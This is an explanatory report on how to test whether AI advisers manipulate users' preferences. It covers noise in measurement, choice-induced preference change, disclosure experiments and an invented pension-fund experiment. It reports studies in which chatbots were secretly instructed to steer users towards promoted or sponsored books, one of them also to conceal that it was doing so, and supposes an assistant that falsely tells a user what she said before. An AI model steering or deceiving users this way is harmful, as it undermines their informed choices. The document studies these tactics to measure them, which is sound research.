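Suppose employees rate the two funds on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 favours the house fund. One employee is indifferent, with a settled rating of 50, but each answer she gives includes a random error that is equally likely to push it up or down. On Monday she answers 43. If the tester asks again on Tuesday, she has a 50% chance of answering above 50, even if nobody has mentioned pensions to her since. If she does, a tester who counts everyone who crosses the midpoint, as Akbulut and colleagues did, would record a changed belief.

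People with a mild preference cross the midpoint too. If an employee's settled rating is 45 and her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, she answers above 50 whenever the error exceeds half a standard deviation:

chance of answering above 50 = P(error > 5) = P(Z > 0.5) ≈ 31%

Here Z is the error measured in standard deviations. Her first answer being below 50 makes no difference, as long as her errors on the two days are unrelated. Even with a settled rating of 40, she would cross the midpoint 16% of the time.

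A control group shows how many people cross without the assistant, and the tester can subtract that number. This removes the noise only if answers are equally noisy in both groups. A conversation might make answers noisier by raising points that an employee has no time to weigh, or steadier by helping her think. In each row below, employees began with a settled rating of 45 and a first answer under 50:

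| | Settled rating at the second asking | Standard deviation of the error | Answers above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 45 | 10 | 31% |
| Assistant makes answers noisier | 45 | 20 | 40% |
| Assistant makes answers steadier | 45 | 5 | 16% |
| Assistant makes answers steadier and moves everyone | 47.5 | 5 | 31% |

In the second row, the assistant appears to have changed the minds of 9 employees in 100, although nobody's settled rating moved. In the last row, the assistant moved everybody towards the house fund, but the comparison with the control group shows no effect.

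Average ratings are safer than counts of people whose ratings crossed a threshold, because symmetric errors of any size cancel out in an average. Errors can't be symmetric near the ends of the scale, though, where there is no room for them in one direction. The tester can also ask some employees in each group the same question twice, with an unrelated task in between, and check whether answers vary by the same amount in each group.

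### Choosing something and then liking it

Psychologists spent half a century studying whether choosing an item makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls, but noise can produce the same pattern. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance: people feel discomfort at having acted against their tastes, and they relieve it by adjusting those tastes. If this is right, an assistant that gets an employee to pick the house fund once has also made her like it more.

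Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the experiment would produce this pattern even if nobody's tastes changed. They illustrated the problem with a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom, who found three stickers, A, B and C, that a child had rated equally. A child who chose A over B then had to choose between B and C. Only 37% chose B, compared with 53% of children who had received A without choosing it. Rejecting B seemed to have made children like it less.

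But suppose that each child had slight preferences all along, too slight for the ratings to pick up. Three stickers have six possible orders, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of these three:

- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- C, A, B

B beats C in only the first. Children with perfectly stable preferences would therefore choose B about a third of the time, which is close to how often they did.

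Chen and Risen tested the same idea on 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th and 9th prints after the first ranking, and the other half chose only after the second. In the group that chose early, the chosen print's rise and the rejected print's fall between the two rankings added up to an average of 2.20 places. In the group that chose late, they added up to 1.75 places. A choice can't affect an earlier ranking, so the 1.75 places must come from what the choice reveals about the students' existing preferences. Someone who will pick the 9th print probably liked it better than her first ranking suggested, and her second ranking is likely to correct the error. The 0.45-place difference between the groups could easily have been chance.

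Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated but can be partly rescued. The result with the art prints doesn't depend on the proof.

Better-controlled studies suggest that choosing does change preferences, but by much less than psychologists had thought. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled the four effects then available from studies that controlled for choices revealing existing preferences. The average was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional experiments. In one of the four studies, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations shown for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only nonsense letters, so their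 choices could not reflect their tastes. They still came to rate the destinations they thought they had picked more highly, but not those a computer picked for them. A later meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, also concludes that choosing changes preferences.

The artefact matters more to a tester than the small real effect, because she can reproduce it by accident. If she compares the before and after ratings of employees who bought the house fund after talking to the assistant, the ratings will probably have risen even if the assistant had no influence, since buyers are disproportionately people whose first rating was too low. The same thing happens if she studies only the employees who "followed the advice". She can avoid the artefact by comparing everyone she assigned to the assistant with everyone she assigned to the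 baseline, whatever they bought.

### How long the influence lasts

In 2003 Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray showed that a recommender's influence can outlast its use. Their shopping agent asked people how much they cared about some of a product's attributes but not others. The attributes it asked about then counted for more in what people bought, and still did in later choices people made without the agent.

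This is good evidence that the agent affected more than people's answers on the screen in front of them. It doesn't show that the shoppers were wronged, since they may have taken the agent's questions as advice about which attributes matter. A pension assistant that always starts by asking how much an employee values a familiar name could influence her choice of fund, and later her choice of insurance, without recommending anything.

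Dan Cosley and colleagues, also in 2003, had users of a film recommender re-rate films they had rated some time before. When the site displayed a prediction that the researchers had altered, users' new ratings moved towards it. These users had already rated the films, so the influence wasn't limited to films they knew nothing about. But they could see the prediction as they gave the new rating, so it may have affected only that answer. The effect could still last if the recommender stores the new rating and uses it as a measure of the user's taste in later predictions.

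The longest follow-up comes from another experiment on holiday destinations. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, participants still rated destinations as more desirable three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than following a computer's instructions. Izuma and Murayama doubt this finding because the control choices took place three years after the others, and nobody knows whether people chose as consistently then as they had at the start. They also point out that the study reported a significant difference from the control condition immediately after the choice but not three years later.

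Choice-blindness experiments avoid part of the problem by misleading people about what they chose. In the best-known version, a participant picks the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter uses sleight of hand to give her the photograph she rejected, then asks why she chose it. Many people don't notice the switch and give reasons. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness to show that choices can affect later preferences, and discussed the result as a reply to Chen and Risen. Because the experimenter decided which face the participant would believe she had chosen, her later liking for that face can't simply be a taste that her original choice revealed. Leaving out the people who notice the switch can bias the results, because those who miss it may have cared little about either face and would have been more likely to change their answer anyway.

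In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues used the method to give people false feedback about their own answers to political questions. The resulting changes in attitude were still measurable a week later. This is worrying for assistants that keep a memory of the user. If the pension assistant falsely tells an employee that she "said last month that she preferred the house fund", she may accept the claim and begin to find reasons for it.

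In the pension case, the tester could check whether the shift lasts by asking both groups again after three months, on a plain form without the assistant. By then more employees in the assistant's group will own the house fund, and people tend to value what they own, as the mug experiment suggested. It would therefore help to add a choice between two unfamiliar funds that differ in the same ways as the original pair. If the assistant's group still leans towards the one that resembles the house fund, the conversation probably changed what these employees look for in a fund or what they believe about funds in general.

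How long a shift lasts is weak evidence of whether it was legitimate. An employee who learns how fees accumulate may remember it for life, and so may one who believes a lie about the outside fund. A shift that fades can still do damage, because many people sign a pension form once and never look at it again, so the company needs the influence to last only until they sign.

### What disclosure can reveal

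A tester who tells employees about the influence can also vary when she tells them. Suppose that 40% choose the house fund without the assistant and 55% choose it with the assistant and no disclosure. She adds one group that reads about the assistant's methods and the company's commission before the conversation. Another group reads the same statement after choosing and may then revise. Three possible patterns of results, all invented, are:

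| | No disclosure | Disclosure before | Disclosure after, with a chance to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shift depended on concealment | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| The assistant had already formed a preference | 55% | 41% | 54% |
| The influence works in the open | 55% | 54% | 54% |

In the second pattern, a warning protects people only if it comes before they choose. Employees who are told afterwards have already found reasons to like the house fund, or don't bother to change the form. In the third, the assistant may have given employees a good reason, such as lower fees, that still holds when they know about the commission. But a nudge that works even when disclosed, such as the ticked box with a note explaining it, produces the same figures.

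Each pattern also has a less interesting explanation. If nobody read the disclosure, the results would look like the third row, so the tester should ask employees afterwards what it said. People may also read and believe the disclosure without knowing how to correct for the influence. For example, someone told that an assistant "may favour certain funds" can't tell how much to discount its advice.

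Disclosure can also make people distrust good advice. An employee who is annoyed about the commission may reject the house fund even though it is cheaper and suits her. To check for this, the tester could attach the same disclosure to an assistant that gives complete and balanced information. If employees stop following that assistant too, the disclosure has made them suspicious of advice in general, and their rejection of the original assistant's advice would be only weak evidence that the original shift depended on concealment.

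### Nudges announced in advance

Researchers have mostly tested disclosure on defaults. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments a person would want if she became too ill to say. The form came with default answers. Some participants learned about the defaults beforehand and others afterwards, and they could then revise their answers. The defaults still affected their choices. According to a talk by Hagmann (2014), one of the researchers, the participants were 216 *New York Times* readers and 543 Carnegie Mellon alumni, with an average age of around 50. The six questions covered their overall goal for care and treatments such as resuscitation, dialysis and feeding tubes.

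Few people have a firm view about feeding tubes before somebody asks, so these defaults may have helped form preferences that participants then saw no reason to give up. But the directive was hypothetical, and some people may not have thought it worth changing. The persistence of the effect rules out only the explanation that defaults work because people don't know about them.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2016) ran a laboratory experiment with a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions. The default raised contributions. Telling people its purpose, with or without a statement that it might influence them, made no significant difference. In this early version of the paper, the researchers called the results somewhat inconclusive when people were told only that the default might influence them. Many participants probably shared the goal of reducing emissions,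 so learning the default's purpose may have given them a reason to keep it. A company that disclosed a commission on a default option would instead give employees a reason to switch to another option.

The wider evidence points the same way. *‘Fear of the Light’?* (2023), a meta-analysis by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, pooled 19 studies that compared transparent nudges with opaque ones and found no difference in effectiveness. The result did not vary meaningfully between online, laboratory and field experiments, or between subjects such as food, health and the environment. People who want to nudge honestly therefore seem to lose little by disclosing what they are doing, but disclosure may not protect people from nudges they don't want.

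### Warnings about a biased AI

AI systems can make arguments as well as set defaults, so disclosure might work differently for them. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested it on opinionated writing assistants, which can shift their users' attitudes. The researchers warned some writers about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither warning detectably reduced the shift, possibly because the writers had produced the argument partly in their own words and because learning where a sentence came from doesn't make it less convincing.

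There is less evidence on financial advice. Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, describes an experiment that randomises a short disclaimer beside a recommended portfolio. The draft labels its results as simulated placeholders, so they are not yet evidence of whether disclaimers work. The disclaimer also describes the limits of the recommendation rather than disclosing that an adviser has an interest in what people choose.

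In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 British participants talk for up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 and then make a hypothetical choice between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to promote one of the novels, picked at random, by playing up its strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying.

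In one conversation, the assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, to a participant who liked fantasy and crime. It conceded that a fantasy reader might prefer *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish fall from the sky. Then it praised the participant's openness to new genres and gave that as a reason to choose *Norwegian Wood*. It would be hard to call this argument false, but if the assistant had been told to promote *Kafka*, it would presumably have cited the participant's taste for fantasy instead.

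Reversing the instructions changed the choices of about 36% of participants. The experiment had no neutral assistant, so we can't tell how much either version changed what people would otherwise have chosen. Werner and colleagues argue that a neutral baseline would always fall between the two versions. That seems likely, but the baseline could be close to one of them, and then nearly all of the 36 points would come from steering in one direction.

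After choosing, participants had to say whether the assistant had tried to influence them, with a possible £2 bonus for the right answer. About 61% said it had, and nearly all of these also identified the direction. Steering clearly affected their choices too, though perhaps less than it affected those of the 39% who hadn't noticed. This comparison can't establish how much awareness protects people, because Werner and colleagues didn't randomise who noticed. Participants who disliked the promoted book from the start may have been quicker to notice the steering, and any who noticed only when asked were unaware while choosing. Everyone also knew from the instructions that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so the 36% is the effect of steering on people who had already received a general warning.

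### Labels on sponsored books

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues tested a more specific warning. In addition to the chatbots described earlier, one chatbot pushed the sponsored titles openly. Participants learned beforehand that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a label. Another chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored titles while hiding that it was doing so. The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero:

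| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Pushed them, no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Pushed them, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Pushed them, told to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which Salvi and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so the warning and labels may have helped moderately. The researchers also ran these two conditions in separate waves, in January and February 2026, so the participants may have differed. Even so, most of the influence clearly remained.

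That doesn't mean people understood the influence and accepted it. The low detection score in the labelled condition suggests that many readers saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. The label may also have been in the wrong place, since a label on a sponsored book doesn't warn readers that the chatbot has undersold the alternatives. Without disclosure, the chatbot attached caveats or lukewarm language to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and it wrote about 67 more words about each sponsored book. Its treatment of the alternatives was more closely associated with people's choices than its praise was, although the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random.

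The chatbot told to hide its aims was less effective than the one without that instruction, largely because it used the same tactics more sparingly. So the biggest shift in the experiment didn't depend on careful concealment. The labelled chatbot might pass a standard that forbids only hidden influence, while moving more people than the secretive one. Ashton and Franklin would reject that standard, since they think a person can be manipulated even when she knows about the influence and how it works.

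Salvi and colleagues also tested whether participants still wanted their chosen book after disclosure. Participants could first keep the book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no detectable difference between conditions. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored titles and offered the same choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three conditions where the chatbot pushed sponsored titles, and by 3.2 points where it only placed them first. The fall with a search page was 1.2 points, which could have been due to chance. If 35% kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means about one in seven of them gave it up.

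Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had produced real conviction, but the evidence for that is fairly weak. Most participants preferred a dollar to the book from the start, so they had little conviction to lose. Those who kept the book showed only that they valued it at more than a dollar, and they may still have wished they had chosen another. The fall was also just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, which suggests either that they learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels, or that they reacted badly to hearing the experiment described as manipulation.

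A stricter test would let participants choose again from the whole catalogue after the explanation. A second group would choose again without the explanation, to show how many people switch anyway. If sponsored titles remained as popular in the first group as in the second, knowing about the influence would have made no difference to what people wanted. Repeating the choice a month later would show whether those preferences lasted.

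## One invented experiment read by all five standards

All the results in this experiment are invented. A tester randomly assigns 4,000 employees to four groups of 1,000. Each employee chooses between fund A, run by an outside firm, and fund B, the house fund, which pays the company a commission. One group reads a balanced fact sheet. The other three talk to the company's AI adviser, which gives them all the same facts but varies which fund it describes first and whether it mentions the commission.

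| | Chose fund B |
|---|---|
| Balanced fact sheet | 40% |
| Adviser leads with B | 62% |
| Adviser leads with A | 42% |
| Adviser discloses the commission, then leads with B | 54% |

Two groups then choose again. In one, the adviser had led with B without disclosing the commission, and the tester now tells these employees about it. Of the 620 who had chosen B, 130 switch to A, and of the 380 who had chosen A, 30 switch to B. That leaves 520 in B, or 52%. She tells the fact-sheet group nothing new, to see how many people switch anyway. Of the 400 who had chosen B, 60 switch to A, and of the 600 who had chosen A, 60 switch to B, so B's share stays at 40%.

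With the fact sheet as the baseline, the adviser that leads with B causes a shift of 22 points:

62% − 40% = 22 points

95% interval = 22 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000), or about 18 to 26 points

People who hold any of the five standards can accept this figure.

### Who follows the order

By the standard of stable preferences, the comparison that matters is between the two advisers that give the same facts in a different order. Leading with B instead of A raises B's share by 20 points. Goldin and Reck's formula, derived earlier, then gives:

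share of consistent choosers = 0.42 + 0.38 = 80%

share of consistent choosers who prefer B = 0.42 / 0.80 = 52.5%

Of every 1,000 employees, 420 would choose B, the house fund, in either order, 380 would choose A in either order, and 200 would choose whichever option is mentioned first. The tester has no evidence that the order moved anyone against a stable preference, but the choices of the 200 are suspect. She also shouldn't announce that most consistent choosers want the house fund. Of the 800 consistent choosers, 52.5% chose it, but the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 55%. Among all employees, between 42% and 62% prefer B. If some people avoid whatever a company's adviser mentions first, that range widens to between 4% and 100%.

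Printing the fact sheet in two orders could change this reading. If the order changes the choices of 14% of employees on paper, as in the earlier example, but 20% in conversation, the adviser may have made people more dependent on the presentation, though with 500 sheets of each kind the 6-point difference could still be chance. If the order changes the choices of 30% on paper, the adviser would look like an improvement.

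The 42% and the 40% could mean that talking to the adviser has no effect unless the adviser leads with B. The same figures would also appear if every conversation pushed employees 12 points towards B and the order then added or subtracted 10. Testing an adviser that showed both funds side by side would help to separate these explanations, because about 40% would choose B under the first and 52% under the second.

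### The path without the adviser

The standard of the user's path without the system has a precise form in the model that Carroll and colleagues illustrate with Alice and her assistant. They compare the system with one that does nothing. Let θ be a person's state of mind at a given moment, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let ξ^θ be the sequence of these states over time. A system that follows policy π influences her if:

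P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and each side is a probability distribution over the paths her state of mind might take. The definition therefore allows people to change on their own. If the fact sheet counts as doing nothing, the 120 employees in that group who switched when asked again were following their natural paths.

By this standard, the adviser that leads with B almost certainly influenced employees, since a 22-point difference in choices is hard to explain if their beliefs, preferences and attention were all the same. It may not have changed their preferences, though. Some may have taken the first fund they heard about without liking it any better.

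The fact sheet is also an intervention, since without the adviser employees might have received only an enrolment form. Suppose the tester adds a fifth group with just the form, and 58% of them choose B because they recognise the company's name. If this group represents the undisturbed path, the adviser that leads with B is only 4 points from it, a difference that could be chance, while the fact sheet is 18 points from it. The tester would then have to object more to the fact sheet than to the adviser.

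This result would be a problem for anyone who treated every departure from the natural path as illegitimate. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that forbids a system to change that path at all, and find that in most of their examples the system can comply only by doing nothing.

### The commission and the order

Someone who judges the manner of influence will want to know why the adviser leads with B. These results can't show that, because the tester chose the order herself. She could let the adviser choose the order and then apply the changed-interest test described earlier by moving the commission to fund A.

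Disclosing the commission first lowers B's share by 8 points (95% interval about 4 to 12), just over a third of the 22-point shift. This is evidence that part of the shift depended on employees not knowing about the commission, which matters if only hidden influence counts as manipulation. The remaining 14 points are harder to classify, because an employee can know that the company earns a commission without realising that the order affects her choice. On Klenk's account, those 14 points are objectionable too if the company chose the order only because it works.

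The tester should also read the transcripts to check that the adviser gave the same facts. Salvi and colleagues used a helpful method for this kind of check, coding each book description separately for eleven sales tactics and then comparing sponsored books with the others. On 75 descriptions, two researchers reached an average agreement of 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is far better than readers managed on the borderline cases in the study by Akbulut and colleagues. If the adviser gave warnings only about fund A that applied equally to B, the tester could object to how it presented the funds, whatever its reason for the order.

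### Second thoughts about fund B

After learning about the commission, 490 of the 620 B buyers (79%) kept the fund. The standard of the user's own verdict concerns what users think of the influence, so the tester has to ask them about it directly rather than treat keeping the fund as approval, as the company might.

The net fall of 10 points also exaggerates what disclosure did, if people in this group switch as readily as those who read the fact sheet. The fact-sheet total didn't move, but 15% of its B buyers left and 10% of its A buyers joined. These flows cancelled out only because the group had more A buyers than B buyers. At the same rates, the group whose adviser led with B would have changed without any disclosure:

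leave B: 15% × 620 = 93

join B: 10% × 380 = 38

new total in B: 620 − 93 + 38 = 565, or 56.5%

Asking again could therefore account for 5.5 of the 10 points, leaving 4.5 for disclosure. But the rates may not apply to employees who followed the order, who may be less settled than other B buyers, or more settled because of the conversation. The tester can find out by splitting this group at random, telling one half about the commission and only asking the other half again. Disclosure would account for all 10 points if the second half stayed at 62%, and for none if it also fell to 52%.

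Comparing the two groups after both have had a second chance avoids this problem. B's share is then 52% in one group and 40% in the other, so more than half of the original shift remains after a second chance and knowledge of the commission.

The tester should also put the question about acceptance to the group whose adviser led with A. Equal approval of both versions wouldn't show which is better, as with Mary and Thomas in Sunstein's examples.

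### What the shift costs

To judge the quality of the decisions, the tester needs to know more about the funds. Suppose B is the same as A except that its annual fee is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each employee invests £10,000. Every B buyer then loses £50 a year:

220 extra buyers × £50 = £11,000 a year for every 1,000 employees who use the adviser

The 95% interval for the shift corresponds to a cost of about £9,000 to £13,000. Since every B buyer loses the same amount, the tester needs to know only the net number of extra buyers, not who switched. Disclosing the commission first reduces the cost to £7,000, and disclosing it afterwards, with a chance to revise, reduces it to £6,000.

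The fact sheet doesn't do well by this standard either, because 400 of its readers still bought the more expensive fund, at a total cost of £20,000 a year. Under the stability standard, the 420 employees who would choose B in either order prefer it, but under this one they are paying £50 a year for nothing. The tester could ask B buyers which fund charges more and why they chose theirs. If most know about the higher fee and would rather pay it to stay with a company they trust, B offers them something that A doesn't, and she can no longer call their choice a mistake.

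If B is riskier than A rather than more expensive, the tester can't judge harm from the 22 points alone. The tester would also need to know how much risk each employee was willing to bear, preferably measured before the advice was given. The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues had the same limitation.

### Disagreements that more data would not settle

With 100,000 employees in each group, the margin of error on the 22-point shift would fall from about 4 points to 0.4. If the percentages stayed the same, the tester could be confident that a small majority of consistent choosers prefer B, but the five standards would still disagree on other points.

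Suppose instead that B is the *cheaper* fund by 0.5 points, and the company puts it first only for the commission. The same 220 extra buyers now gain £11,000 a year together. Two people can agree on these figures and still judge the shift differently. Someone who judges decisions by their results will welcome it, while someone who judges the manner of influence may still object that the company would have steered employees just as readily towards a worse fund.

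The same is true of the 200 employees in every 1,000 who follow the order. A larger sample would estimate their share more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the order overrides a hidden preference or merely breaks a tie for people who have none. Even people who agree that it breaks a tie may disagree about whether the company should profit from it.

The hardest disagreement is over which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no behaviour by the system is best according to all the preferences a person might come to have. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob now wants never to see them, but if he became a believer he would always want to. Most of us side with the present Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can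 make the influence seem desirable. The percentages in our experiment would be the same whether an employee who learns to value a familiar company is like Bob or like someone who learns to enjoy opera.

### What to decide before the experiment

A tester who picks her standard after seeing these results could defend almost any verdict on the adviser. She should therefore settle at least five things in advance and publish them:

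1. **Primary outcome.** She should name the standard she is applying and the one result that will decide the matter. If she runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has about a 23% chance of at least one. Publishing predictions also exposes the wrong ones. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that a warning and labels would reduce sponsored choices, and that people would stand by their books after the debriefing. Their results supported neither prediction.
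2. **Baseline.** She has to choose between the fact sheet, the bare enrolment form and another adviser, and should be able to say why that is the right alternative. Whichever she uses, half the copies should list each fund first.
3. **Smallest shift that matters.** Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect of the labels. With 1,000 per group, the pension tester has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 6 points. If she is judging harm, she can set the threshold by the money at stake. If she objects to false claims as such, no shift is too small to matter.
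4. **Delay before re-asking.** After ten minutes, employees may just repeat the answer they remember. After six months, they will have heard about the funds from other people. Whatever delay she chooses, it should be the same for every group she compares.
5. **Debriefing.** Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The pension tester should explain the experiment to all four groups, in wording she has fixed beforehand. She can't do this until she has finished measuring, so a longer delay leaves employees under the adviser's influence for longer. If the pensions are real, she should hold back the investments until after the debriefing and let everyone choose again.
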